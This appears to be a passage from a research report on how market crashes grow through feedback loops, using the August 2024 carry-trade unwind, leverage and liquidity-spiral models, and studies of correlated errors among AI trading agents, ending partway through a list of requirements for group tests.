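The market turbulence of August 2024 is a useful test of whether the six questions work beyond the two crashes they were drawn from, because investigators have data on both positions and trading.

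In a *carry trade*, an investor borrows in a currency with low interest rates, such as the yen, and invests in one with higher rates. The trade earns small, steady profits until the borrowed currency suddenly rises. By early August 2024 the Bank of Japan had raised interest rates and the yen was climbing. On Friday 2 August the US government published mildly disappointing employment figures, and on Monday the Nikkei 225, a leading index of Japanese shares, fell 12.4%. In *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024*, written for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues (2024) put yen carry trades at very roughly ¥40 trillion ($250 billion) before the fall.

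Traders with different labels may still have held the same positions. BIS's *Hedge fund exposure to the carry trade* (2024) compares the monthly returns of different categories of hedge fund with those of a carry-trade index, after adjusting for general market movements. Several categories had become more sensitive to the carry trade, including multi-strategy funds, which are supposed to depend less on any single bet. These funds had also become more exposed to Japanese shares, and their leverage was 4:1, or 14:1 including derivatives. The data stop before August, so they show a shared exposure building up but not who sold.

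Losses mostly tracked that exposure. The yen rose the most, and the Mexican peso fell the most among the high-interest currencies that carry traders buy. But Bitcoin and Ethereum also lost up to 20%, which Aquilina and colleagues take as a sign that private traders were closing unrelated positions to meet margin calls. The clearing house for Japanese futures had raised the collateral it required on long positions in share indexes by 60% to 80%. The failure did not require different kinds of traders, because identical carry traders with the same leverage would have run into much the same trouble.

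Some momentum funds had bet against the yen while it was falling, and probably switched to buying it after it began to rise in July, which pushed it up further. In the stock market, the main problem was a shortage of liquidity. *Analysis of Japanese Stock Market Turbulence in Early August 2024* (2025), by Japan's Financial Services Agency, used records of individual orders in Nikkei futures and found no dominant seller. Buyers initiated 49.4% of trading by value over the whole day, close to the year's average of 49.7%, although sellers predominated from late morning until about 2 p.m. But orders within five price steps of the best price had shrunk to about a quarter of their average.

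Each dollar traded also moved the price more than three times as far as usual. This is weaker evidence, because the ratio would rise even if traders simply agreed that the news was bad and lowered their prices.

The FSA's data also show roughly who withdrew. High-frequency traders placed 78.5% of the waiting buy orders near the best price on an average day in 2024, and 73.8% on 5 August. Given how much the order book shrank, their buy orders fell by about 77% and everyone else's by about 70%. Nearly everyone who normally supplied liquidity therefore seems to have pulled back together, whereas Khandani and Lo suspected that one kind of trader had left the market in 2007. High-frequency traders' share did drop further during the afternoon, however.

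The unwinding began in July and was at its worst on a single day. Circuit breakers halted trading in Nikkei futures at 1:26 p.m. and again at 2:27 p.m., so neither the weekend nor the first halt had ended the trouble. By Friday, without intervention by the authorities, the S&P 500 had regained all it had lost since Monday, and Japanese shares had regained most of their losses. In these respects the episode resembles 2007 much more than 2010.

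One part of the August 2024 turmoil was more like the crash of May 2010. Before the US market opened on 5 August, the VIX, an index of expected swings in the S&P 500, jumped by 180% to almost 66. The exchange company Cboe calculates the VIX from the prices of options, contracts that investors use to insure against such swings. *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024* (Todorov and Vilkov, 2024) attributes much of the jump to market makers who had already sold many options and wanted to avoid selling more. They raised their selling prices by more than their buying prices. The VIX uses the midpoint between the two, so if a market maker changes a pair of quotes from 5 and 15 cents to 10 and 30, the midpoint doubles even if nobody trades.

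A higher VIX can then lead other investors to cut their positions, in which case the market makers' caution would have contributed to the selling. It cannot have started the fall in Tokyo, where the stock market had closed before that morning's VIX readings began. Cboe, which owns the index and has an interest in defending it, disputes how artificial the jump was. According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Spike Isn't That Surprising in Panicked Market* (2024), the company accepted that thin trading played a part but considered the surge justified by fears of contagion. Fear and thin trading could both have contributed.

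Meng and Chen list August 2024 as an example of "homogeneous algorithmic responses", but the BIS and FSA analyses do not show that. They describe hedge funds and private Japanese currency traders who had borrowed to make related bets, and they contain no evidence that these investors used similar algorithms, or in many cases any algorithm.

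## Calculating how each kind of failure grows

Both crashes grew in rounds, because each wave of selling gave someone else a reason to sell. The *loop gain*, g, is the size of each round divided by the size of the round before. If a first shock moves prices by x, the total move is

x + gx + g²x + … = x/(1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. At g = 0.5 the total is twice the shock, and at g = 0.9 it is ten times the shock. At 1 or above the rounds do not die out, and the move continues until something outside the formula stops it.

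This arithmetic applies to both correlated and interactive failures, but g depends on different things in each. Two small models show what those things are, using numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates for either crash.

### Funds that hold the same positions

Suppose several market-neutral funds hold the same portfolio. Their long and short positions add up to G, and each fund keeps its leverage at L.

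1. Prices move against the funds by a fraction x, so they lose G·x.
2. To bring leverage back to L, they cut positions by L times the loss, or L·G·x.
3. The market has depth D, which means that trades of size S move prices by S/D. The cuts therefore move prices against the funds by another L·G·x/D.

The second price move is L·G/D times the first, so g = L·G/D. Suppose L is 8 and G/D is 0.1, meaning that closing every position would move prices by 10%. Then g is 0.8. A 0.5% shock causes further moves of 0.4%, 0.32% and so on, for a total of 2.5% including the initial shock.

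If the funds are instead split into two equal groups with no shared holdings, each trading in shares with depth D, each group has positions of G/2. This lowers g to 0.4, so a 0.5% shock to both groups grows to only 0.83%. The shock grows most when all the funds have the same holdings. *Bank Panics and Fire Sales, Insolvency and Illiquidity* (2017) assumes this of banks, and notes that it produces the strongest possible effect from forced sales.

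The split helps because the funds now sell into twice the depth. If the two groups just divided the original shares between them, each would face a depth of D/2, and g would still be 0.8.

A fund that borrows more starts with larger positions and must sell more after each dollar of loss. If the funds' total capital is W, then G = L·W and g = L²·W/D, so doubling leverage quadruples the loop gain. The table keeps capital fixed and applies a 0.5% shock. Its last two columns also account for positions shrinking as the funds sell, which the simple formula ignores.

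| Leverage | Loop gain at the start | Total move, simple formula | Total move as positions shrink | Capital lost as positions shrink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.05 | 0.53% | 0.53% | 1.1% |
| 4:1 | 0.20 | 0.63% | 0.62% | 2.5% |
| 6:1 | 0.45 | 0.91% | 0.90% | 5.3% |
| 8:1 | 0.80 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 15% |
| 10:1 | 1.25 | No limit | 6.8% | 51% |

At 10:1 leverage, the price moves grow for four rounds of selling and then shrink because the funds have less left to sell. In this model, the leverage Khandani and Lo considered common in 2007, from 4:1 to 10:1, covers almost the whole range from harmless to ruinous.

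The model leaves out traders who buy when prices are low. If their purchases cancel a fraction b of the total move, the total becomes x/(1 − g + b). With g at 0.8 and b at 0.3, the 0.5% shock grows to 1% instead of 2.5%. If those buyers arrive late, prices fall the full amount first and then rebound, as they did on 10 August 2007.

Depth also changes during a crisis. If D drops by a third, g rises from 0.8 to 1.2. Khandani and Lo found that in 2007 price impact had risen sharply before the worst losses. *Suffocating Fire Sales* (2020) describes a more general process in which institutions may sell because of leverage limits, their own risk policies or investor withdrawals, and rounds of selling repeat until no institution needs to sell.

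A fund calculating g would know its own leverage but not G, because G includes other funds' positions. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) gives the recent example of a forced sale by the hedge fund Situational Awareness. The fund had borrowed enough from its brokers to reach 4:1 leverage, and had concentrated its purchases in chip, memory, data-center and power companies that many other investors also owned. Whether 4:1 was safe depended partly on how much those investors held.

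### Liquidity spirals

In the model above, lenders let the funds return to their old leverage, but in a crisis lenders often allow less. The *margin* on a position is the part of its price that traders must pay with their own capital, so a 20% margin permits leverage of 5:1. In the crash of October 1987, one New York bank raised its margins for some borrowers from 20% to 25%. A borrower with $100 million of positions and $20 million of capital would have had to sell $20 million of positions even if it had lost nothing.

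*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2007) models both effects. In the model, some customers want to sell now, others will want to buy later, and speculators use borrowed money to hold the shares in between. In a *loss spiral*, falling prices reduce the speculators' capital, so they sell, and prices fall further. In a *margin spiral*, falling prices make lenders expect more volatility, so they raise margins, which also forces the speculators to sell.

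When customers are selling and speculators have run out of spare capital, losing another dollar of capital lowers the price by

1/(k − l) = (1/k) × [1 + l/k + (l/k)² + …]

with k = 2c/(γσ²) and l = y₀ − y₁ × (dc/dp). Here c is the margin per share, γ measures how much customers dislike risk, and σ² is the variance of the share's value. The speculators owned y₀ shares before the shock and hold y₁ after it, and dc/dp is the change in margin per dollar of price change. It is negative if margins rise when prices fall, which makes l larger. The term 1/k is the direct effect: a speculator who loses a dollar must give up 1/c shares, and customers will keep those shares only at a lower price. Each later term is one more trip around the loop, so l/k plays the part of g.

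The two spirals together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. If each spiral had a loop gain of 0.4, it would multiply a shock by 1.67 on its own. Together they would have a loop gain of 0.8 and multiply the shock by 5.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen also show how a market can fail suddenly. In their numerical example, customers want to sell 40 shares worth $120 each, and speculators have $750. Lenders set margins from recent price changes, and at a price of $120 the margin is about $18.60 a share. Holding all 40 shares takes $744, which the speculators can just afford. If they lose $150 elsewhere, they can afford only 32 shares. The price then has to fall, which raises the margin and reduces the number of shares they can afford even further, so the price can't settle near $120. Even without the loss, the market could get stuck at about $86.50, because high margins at that price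 would keep speculators from buying enough to raise it.

Lenders can also stop this spiral. If they know that a price has fallen only because sellers were in a hurry, they expect it to recover and can safely lower the margin. To do this in 2007, lenders would have had to recognise that a portfolio was being sold, even though they could not see the portfolio.

Market makers face the same limit on capital. By the close on 19 October 1987, thirteen of the firms making markets on the New York Stock Exchange had no buying power left. Losses can therefore reduce depth just when leveraged funds need it most, so G and D in the first model are not really independent.

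### A seller that follows trading volume

The loop of 2010 can run without leverage, losses or shared positions. Suppose a program sells a share r of the previous minute's volume, and other traders then pass each contract on m times within the minute. Total volume in minute t is

V(t) = B + r(1 + m) × V(t − 1)

where B is the volume from everyone else. The loop gain is r(1 + m), and below 1 the volume settles at B/[1 − r(1 + m)].

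The table uses the 9% rule from 2010, so r is 0.09. To show the effect of a fixed order, it also assumes that B is 5,900 contracts a minute, the average of the three days before the crash, and that the program stops after 75,000 contracts.

| Times each contract is re-traded (m) | Loop gain | Volume would settle at | Highest volume before the order runs out | Minute in which the program finishes |
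|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 1.1B | 1.1B | 129th |
| 5 | 0.54 | 2.2B | 2.2B | 67th |
| 10 | 0.99 | 100B | 16B | 17th |
| 15 | 1.44 | No limit | 58B | 9th |

With m at 10, volume would take hours to approach 100B, and the program sells all its contracts long before then. Re-trading still shortens the sale from more than two hours to 17 minutes. The real program took about 19 minutes, but the match is a coincidence, since m cannot be determined from the account records.

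This loop doesn't require any two algorithms to be alike, since the program and the resellers follow different rules. In *Feedback effects and changes in the diversity of trading strategies*, a review for the UK government, Zigrand, Shin and Beunza (2011) likewise attribute the loop in the official account to "the interaction of two distinct algorithms". They found it worrying that the official findings on the crash did not explicitly mention feedback loops.

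The model contains no prices. High volume alone does no damage, but a faster sale can supply contracts more quickly than investors willing to keep them will buy. If low prices attract such investors, they buy contracts and reduce m, which slows the loop. If waiting orders disappear instead, each sale moves the price further.

These omissions matter when someone uses the model to judge a remedy. With m at 10, cutting r from 9% to 6% lowers the loop gain to 0.66 and lengthens the sale from 17 minutes to 74. Yet in the simulation by Gao and colleagues, which includes prices and other buyers, the same cut had almost no effect.

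Differences between traders can even make a chain reaction easier to start. In an example that Zigrand and colleagues borrow, each person in a crowd of 1,000 will join a riot only after seeing 20 others rioting, so no riot starts. In a second crowd, ten people riot regardless, ten more join once they see ten rioters, another ten once they see twenty, and so on until all 1,000 are rioting. Stop-loss orders at staggered prices can trigger one another in the same way.

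Uniformity doesn't make a crowd safe. If 20 outsiders started a riot in front of the first crowd, everyone in it would join at once. Zigrand and colleagues add that a crowd made up of copies of its calmest member is very different from one made up of copies of its most excitable member. They also think that feedback loops driven by risk limits, like those of 2007, may be more violent in a uniform population.

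### Markets as ecologies

Real markets contain many strategies, and the amount of money behind each one changes. *Market ecology* treats a trading strategy as a species and the money invested in it as the species' population. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulates a market for one share with three kinds of trader: trend followers, value investors who buy when the share looks cheap, and noise traders who act mostly at random.

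They then calculated how the average return of each strategy i changes when strategy j has a larger share of the total wealth:

G(i,j) = ∂π(i)/∂w(j)

where π is the average return and w the share of wealth. The table gives the results near the point where all three strategies earn the same return, about 2% a year.

| Effect on the return of | More noise traders | More value investors | More trend followers |
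|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.89% | +0.89% | +0.82% |
| Value investors | +26.6% | −10.6% | +22.4% |
| Trend followers | +11.1% | +15.2% | −19.3% |

The numbers on the diagonal measure crowding, the harm that more money in a strategy does to others using it. By this estimate, a rise of ten percentage points in trend followers' share of wealth would cut their annual return by about 1.9 percentage points, nearly all of it. The other numbers measure how different strategies affect each other's returns. Here they are all positive, so different strategies can benefit from one another's presence, though this depends on the mix. When value investors hold 55% of the wealth, more trend followers reduce value investors' returns, while trend followers gain from having more value investors to exploit.

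These figures are long-run averages, so the simulation's volatility is more useful for measuring how a crash grows. Over a simulated 200 years, the three wealth shares together explained 79% of the variation in volatility, which rose with the wealth of trend followers and fell with that of value investors. The worst episodes came when value investors suddenly lost wealth while trend followers still had plenty. Only value investors may use high leverage in this model, up to 8:1, so the traders who steady the market are also the most exposed to a sudden loss. However, Scholl and colleagues did not examine the effect of leverage in detail, and their model simulates trading in steps of about a day, which are too long to represent the crash of 6 May 2010.

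A stable mix of traders may also become unstable as the traders grow more alike. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) models a market of disciplined traders and traders who use rules of thumb. In the basic case, the two types settle into a steady mix. If many traders begin to use similar data and models, crowding like that of August 2007 could change how the types affect each other. A small change could then tip the market abruptly from one state to another. The model is theoretical, and the paper does not test this possibility against market data.

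### Why likeness alone is not enough

If similar algorithms were always dangerous, the currency market should have become more volatile as they spread in 2006 and 2007. *Rise of the Machines*, by Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, studied how dealers traded euros, dollars and yen with each other on EBS, an electronic platform that recorded whether a human or a computer had placed each order.

To measure likeness, they looked at how often computers traded with one another. If every computer wanted to buy at the same moment, none could trade with another computer. They compared two ratios:

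R = [V(HC)/V(CC)] / [V(HH)/V(CH)]

V is trading volume. The first letter shows whether a human (H) or a computer (C) posted the price, and the second shows which of them accepted it. Suppose computers post the price for 20% of trading volume and accept the price for 30%. With random matching, HC, CC, HH and CH are 24%, 6%, 56% and 14% of total volume, and R is 1. If computers trade less with one another, so that CC falls to 3% and HC rises to 27% while HH and CH stay the same, R rises to 2.25.

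R averaged more than 1 for all three currency pairs, and for the euro-dollar pair it exceeded 1 every day. Chaboud and colleagues conclude that the computers' strategies were probably less diverse than the humans'. But the measure is indirect, because R would also rise if computers were quicker to accept outdated human prices.

Volatile days might attract or repel algorithms, so comparing volatility with the amount of algorithmic trading would not show whether the computers affected volatility. Chaboud and colleagues therefore used changes in the share of trading floors equipped for algorithmic trading, which takes months to set up and cannot respond to one day's volatility. Every estimate from this method pointed to lower volatility with more algorithmic trading, although most were statistically indistinguishable from zero. A typical monthly increase in computer trading would have lowered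 annual volatility from about 6.8% to 6.7%.

The formula for the first model helps explain how traders can be alike without making prices more volatile. How alike the traders are determines how much of their positions belongs in G, but g also depends on leverage and depth. With leverage of 8:1 and G/D at 0.01 instead of 0.1, g is only 0.08, and a 0.5% shock grows to 0.54%. Investors who buy shares without borrowing have no leverage to restore, so a thousand identical ones could lose money together without any of them having to sell. The major currency markets are very deep, which fits this explanation, but Chaboud and colleagues had no data on the traders' leverage to test it.

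The direction in which traders react to a price change also matters. Some of the algorithms looked for brief mismatches among the three exchange rates and traded to close them. These algorithms push against a price error, so their loop gain is negative. If g is −0.5, a 0.5% error shrinks to 0.33%, and more traders using the same strategy would shrink it further.

In the same data, similarity among algorithms probably did harm on 16 August 2007. The yen rose sharply at about 6 a.m. and again at noon, New York time. Both times, computers as a group sold dollars and bought yen, mostly from humans, while orders initiated by humans were nearly balanced between buying and selling. Many observers blamed hedge funds and banks for hurriedly closing yen carry trades. But the yen had also risen about 7% against the dollar in one day in October 1998, before the platform allowed algorithmic trading, so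 shared positions and borrowed money were enough to cause such a jump without algorithms.

Average volatility gives little warning of such days. In the formula, raising g from 0.1 to 0.3 increases a shock's total effect by less than a third, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 triples it. Trading algorithms could therefore become steadily more alike for years with little visible effect. In the 2014 version of their study, Chaboud and colleagues conclude that the algorithms' similarity did not appear to worsen the market, "at least not on average".

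## Measuring how alike AI agents' decisions are

Chaboud and colleagues could only infer how alike currency-trading algorithms were, but anyone who can run a set of AI agents can compare their decisions directly. Most such agents run on a *large language model*, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. A developer gives the model instructions, called a prompt, and tools such as a news feed or a link to a broker.

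When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of growing a single variety of crop. The worry is that they could all fail together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use "monoculture collapse" for agents built on similar models that are vulnerable to the same inputs.

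Monoculture can help some people while hurting others. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of the same applicant pool. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none, although some of those were presumably weak candidates. In a second simulation, each employer could hire one person. When all employers used the same model, the best applicants were less likely to be hired, but those who were hired got jobs they liked better because they had more offers to choose from.

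### Where the likeness comes from

Copies of one model given the same prompt produce different answers only because the model picks its words partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. Models from different companies can also be alike, because their training data overlaps and they may learn the same human mistakes from it.

Another source of similarity is tuning, the further training developers usually give a model so that it answers in the way people prefer. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured its effect on Tulu 3, a family of models whose developer released versions from before and after this step. They used the correlation between two copies' errors, which is 0 if one copy's mistakes are unrelated to the other's and 1 if both always fail on the same questions. After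 tuning, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Because these comparisons are between copies of one model, they may partly show that tuning makes a model more consistent with itself, and they don't show that it makes rival companies' models more alike.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, point out that developers of trading agents also borrow from a few published designs, the most popular of which has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Because free financial data is scarce, amateurs' agents tend to use the same few feeds.

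### Putting the same cases to every agent

A basic measurement has four steps.

1. Give every agent the same cases, separately, with the prompt, tools and temperature it will have in use. Repeat each case several times, because one agent may answer it differently on different runs.
2. Count agreement beyond chance. Two agents that choose between buying and selling by tossing a coin agree half the time. A common correction is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), so 80% agreement on such a choice scores 0.6.
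3. Separate shared correct answers from shared errors. If two agents each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right and their errors are independent, they still agree 82% of the time. With several wrong answers to choose from, the tester can count how often two agents give the same one when both are wrong. On a yes-or-no question two wrong agents always agree, so the tester calculates the correlation of their errors instead.
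4. Repeat the test with stressful cases, such as a sudden price fall, a false headline or a broken data feed, and report those results separately.

The right measure of agreement depends on the risk being tested. Shared errors determine whether a group judges better than one of its members. In a market, shared correct answers can also do harm, because even good trades become dangerous when many funds make them, as in 2007. A tester worried about crowding should therefore report how often agents agree overall on what to buy and sell, as well as how often they make the same errors.

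### How many independent agents a group is worth

Averaging independent estimates works because the errors partly cancel. If n agents' errors have the same variance, σ², and an average correlation of c, the variance of the group's average error is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)c]

A group of m independent agents would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of agents*:

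m = n/[1 + (n − 1)c]

As n grows, m approaches 1/c, so adding agents soon stops helping. The same correlation makes a group's trades more one-sided. The last column of the table assumes that 1,000 agents place orders of equal size, each as likely to buy as to sell, with correlation c between them.

| Average correlation (c) | Ten agents are worth | 1,000 agents are worth | Typical gap between the 1,000 agents' buying and selling, relative to independent agents |
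|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 times |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 20 times |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 26 times |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 32 times |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which might look negligible in a test of two agents, makes 1,000 agents worth only about ten.

Begin and colleagues report that ten tuned forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. They measured a correlation of 0.70, and 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70) is about 1.38. The ten were copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, trading in a simulated market on which of two answers to a question was correct. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, against 70.2% for one agent working alone, and markets of 5, 20 and 40 agents did no better.

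Some of the 0.70 correlation may have come from agents following each other, because each saw the current market price before it traded. When Begin and colleagues ran copies of the same model separately, the correlation was 0.59, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. The questions may also have raised the correlation, since a test of popular misconceptions is designed to draw the same wrong answers.

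In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models made rough numerical estimates, and the correlation between two answers from the same model ranged from 0.73 to 0.91. Once the researchers subtracted the model's average error on each question, almost no correlation remained. The random scatter between copies was independent, so averaging 30 answers removed it but not the error that every copy shared on that question.

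### Models from different developers

Adding a different model helps more than adding another copy of the same one. Across four model families, Begin and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to only 2.2 independent agents, compared with 1.4 for ten copies of the same model.

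Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison, using the published answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Picking wrong answers at random would have given 13% and 33%. After the correction for chance, the scores are 0.34 and 0.40.

In the set of 71 models, having different developers did little to reduce agreement. When two models of average accuracy from different companies both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and coming from the same company added only two percentage points. Accuracy mattered more. The regression implies about 74% agreement for two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average. Better models may be converging on the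 same mistakes, or agreement may be higher because the questions they still get wrong are probably the ones with a single tempting wrong answer, which would raise agreement even between models with nothing else in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, because they make shared correct answers look like shared errors. The study of numerical estimates flagged 5.5% of its questions as possibly mislabelled, and removing them changed the models' average error on each question by only about 5%.

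Two tests in other fields also found that models were strongly alike. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models from eight families answered questions about images. Their errors were so correlated that the 17 models were equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters.

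Forecasts of real events are harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.77 on average. This measure would be high even for models with nothing in common, because both errors contain the same outcome. If two forecasters ignored the questions and independently wrote down random numbers between 40% and 60%, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.99. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared error.

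### Eight models predicting share prices

*AI and Financial Fragility* (McClellan, 2025) is the study closest to the trading problem. Eight models from the United States, Canada, France and China predicted the prices of nine companies' shares and two index funds, over periods from a day to a year. The prompt for each of the 440 tasks gave the previous price and four facts about the economy, such as the unemployment rate.

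Most pairs of models agreed closely. Five of the eight models had a median correlation near 1 with the others, and the least similar pair, Claude and Mistral, had a mean correlation of 0.27. The models agreed most on predictions one day ahead, where every median correlation was above 0.82. For predictions three months ahead, Mistral's predictions were negatively correlated with every other model's, with coefficients from −0.48 to −0.77.

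McClellan concludes that if one model predicts a rise, most others will too, so funds that use them could all buy or sell at once. The correlations do not establish this. If one model predicts rises of 1%, 2% and 3% on three occasions and another predicts falls of 3%, 2% and 1%, their correlation is 1, yet a fund following the first would buy every time and a fund following the second would sell. It is also unclear whether McClellan correlated predicted prices or predicted returns. If it was prices, much of the agreement could come from the previous price, which every prompt included. Each correlation for one share over one period also seems to rest on about five predictions. With so few, two unrelated series have a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 about 40% of the time.

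McClellan did not check the predictions against actual prices, and so could not distinguish shared errors from shared correct answers. But the five most similar models scored higher on a mathematics test, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models are more alike. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), Wang and Saxena report that more capable models also acted more alike in a simulated market.

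### Agents that see the market alike

Agents may disagree on ordinary days and still share a blind spot. In April 2026, Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, proposed measuring this separately. In their model, agent i turns the state of the market, S, into a list of features, h(i,S), and then weights the features to forecast a return:

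forecast(i,S) = θ(i) · h(i,S)

The *representation distance* between two agents is the typical difference between their features, and the *forecast distance* is the typical difference between their forecasts:

d(repr) = √[average over S of |h(i,S) − h(j,S)|²]

d(forecast) = √[average over S of (forecast(i,S) − forecast(j,S))²]

Suppose two agents both summarise a share by its recent price trend and its earnings. One gives more weight to the trend and the other to earnings, so they often disagree. Neither has a feature for how many leveraged funds own the share, so both miss the danger if those funds start selling. Changing the weights on trend and earnings would not help.

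Qiu and Han show that, under mild assumptions,

d(forecast) ≤ C₁ × |θ(i) − θ(j)| + C₂ × d(repr)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. As agents' features become more alike, only the difference in their weights leaves room for disagreement. The inequality sets an upper limit on disagreement, averaged over all market states. It does not prove that agents with similar features will all sell in a crisis.

That step is a hypothesis. Qiu and Han propose a critical representation distance, below which agents' trades reinforce one another and the risk of extreme losses rises sharply. They expect this threshold to be greater than zero, so a population would become dangerous before its agents were identical. To find it, they would simulate markets with 15 levels of similarity and look for a bend in the relationship between distance and losses. They also describe a sharper test that would compare two populations,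 first in a calm market and then under stress. The two populations would disagree equally in their forecasts but differ in how similar their agents' features are. Qiu and Han report no results from either experiment and no value for the threshold, although they treat its existence as established in their conclusion.

The distinction is still useful but hard to apply to commercial agents, because a tester who sees only a model's answers cannot compare its internal features with another model's. Even when the tester has full access, two models may store the same information in a different order, so Qiu and Han suggest matching the features before measuring the distance.

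### How a measurement can mislead

Counting the brands of AI models that agents use can overstate how much the agents differ. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any connection. Agents that run on different models may also delegate work to the same ones, which a tester would miss by comparing only the names of the main models. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026), the managing agents came from four model families, but they delegated research to assistants that ran on the same few models. One of these, GPT-5.5, handled about 60% of the delegated steps.

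Averages hide agreement in rare conditions. If agents agree on 60% of decisions on each of 99 ordinary days and on every decision on one day of crisis, the average is 60.4%. Qiu and Han note the same problem with their distances, which depend on how much weight the tester gives each market state. Using only past market conditions gives crises very little weight, so they suggest adding extreme cases or weighting them more heavily. In one such case from Wang and Saxena's experiments, models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all sold their entire position after a single false headline.

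Different prompts sometimes make agents less alike. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation dropped from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. The ten copies were then equivalent to 2.05 independent agents instead of 1.57, nearly as good as using different models. Earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite found that changing the prompt or the temperature did not eliminate a model's tendency to repeat itself. By contrast, the trading agents in *TrustTrade* (2026) often made different decisions in identical market conditions, whatever their design or sources of information. These results are compatible because some tasks leave more room for variation than others. Agents whose decisions vary in an ordinary market may still decide alike in a crisis, when one strong signal may outweigh every difference in their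 prompts. A tester therefore has to measure how varied prompts affect decisions on the agents' own task, including under market stress.

### What the funds of 2007 could not see

Quant funds in 2007 could not have used these tests to find out how crowded their trades were, because rivals kept their models secret. AI agents are easier to study in one respect, because anyone can buy access to the leading commercial models and compare their decisions before the agents trade.

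Such a comparison gives a fund only part of what it would need to know, because prompts, data feeds, positions and leverage are still private. Robinhood, a US broker, reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. That number does not show how many of the accounts would sell the same share on the same day. Researchers have long been able to measure this from trading records, for example by checking whether an unusually large proportion of investors buy or sell the same share in the same period. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey published in November, found no study that had applied such a measure to AI agents trading in live markets.

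## Running AI agents together to find group failures

Comparing decisions that agents make separately shows how similar the agents are, but not what happens when their decisions move a price they can all see. Testing that requires running the agents together in one environment. Researchers have begun to do this in small artificial markets, funds and banks.

### Why testing one agent at a time misses both failures

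Suppose a developer tests a trading agent on many days of market history, and it makes a disastrous trade on 1% of them. A broker then runs 1,000 such agents. If their mistakes are unrelated, about ten agents fail on a typical day, and 50 almost never fail on the same day. If they all share one weakness, all 1,000 fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the other 99. In both cases, each agent scores 99% and an average of ten agents fail per day.

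Historical tests also leave out price impact. An agent in such a test can sell any amount at the recorded price, whereas in both 2007 and 2010 the selling drove prices down.

*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) gives a simple example of an interactive failure. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used automatic pricing for the same book, *The Making of a Fly*. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9963 times its rival's, and the other at 1.270589 times its rival's. Together they raised the price by about 27% a day, until it reached $23,698,655.93. At that rate a $100 book passes $20 million in 52 days. Each rule looks sensible alone. The first slightly undercuts the competition, and the second would suit a seller who did not own the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy once a customer had paid.

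Running each program against a copy of itself would not have shown how the two programs would behave together. Each day, two copies of the first would have lowered the price by about 0.7%, and two copies of the second would have raised it by 61%. A tester would have had to run all three pairings.

### Designing a group test

A test that can find both kinds of failure needs five things.

1. The agents share something that responds to what they do, such as a price or a bank's cash. The tester also runs them with the response switched off, so that they see prices but cannot move them. If a shock moves the price by 1% with the agents disconnected and by 4% with them connected, 1/(1 − g) is 4 and the loop gain is 0.75.
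2. Some groups contain copies of one model and others contain a mix. Seven models can fill six places in 924 different combinations, so a tester should start with the mixes most likely to occur in practice.
3. The tester adds a shock, such as a large seller, a false headline or a broken data feed. A group with a high loop gain can look harmless until something disturbs it.
4. The tester repeats every run many times. If a group collapses in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance that five runs will show no collapse at all. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and 299 if the group collapses in only 1% of runs.
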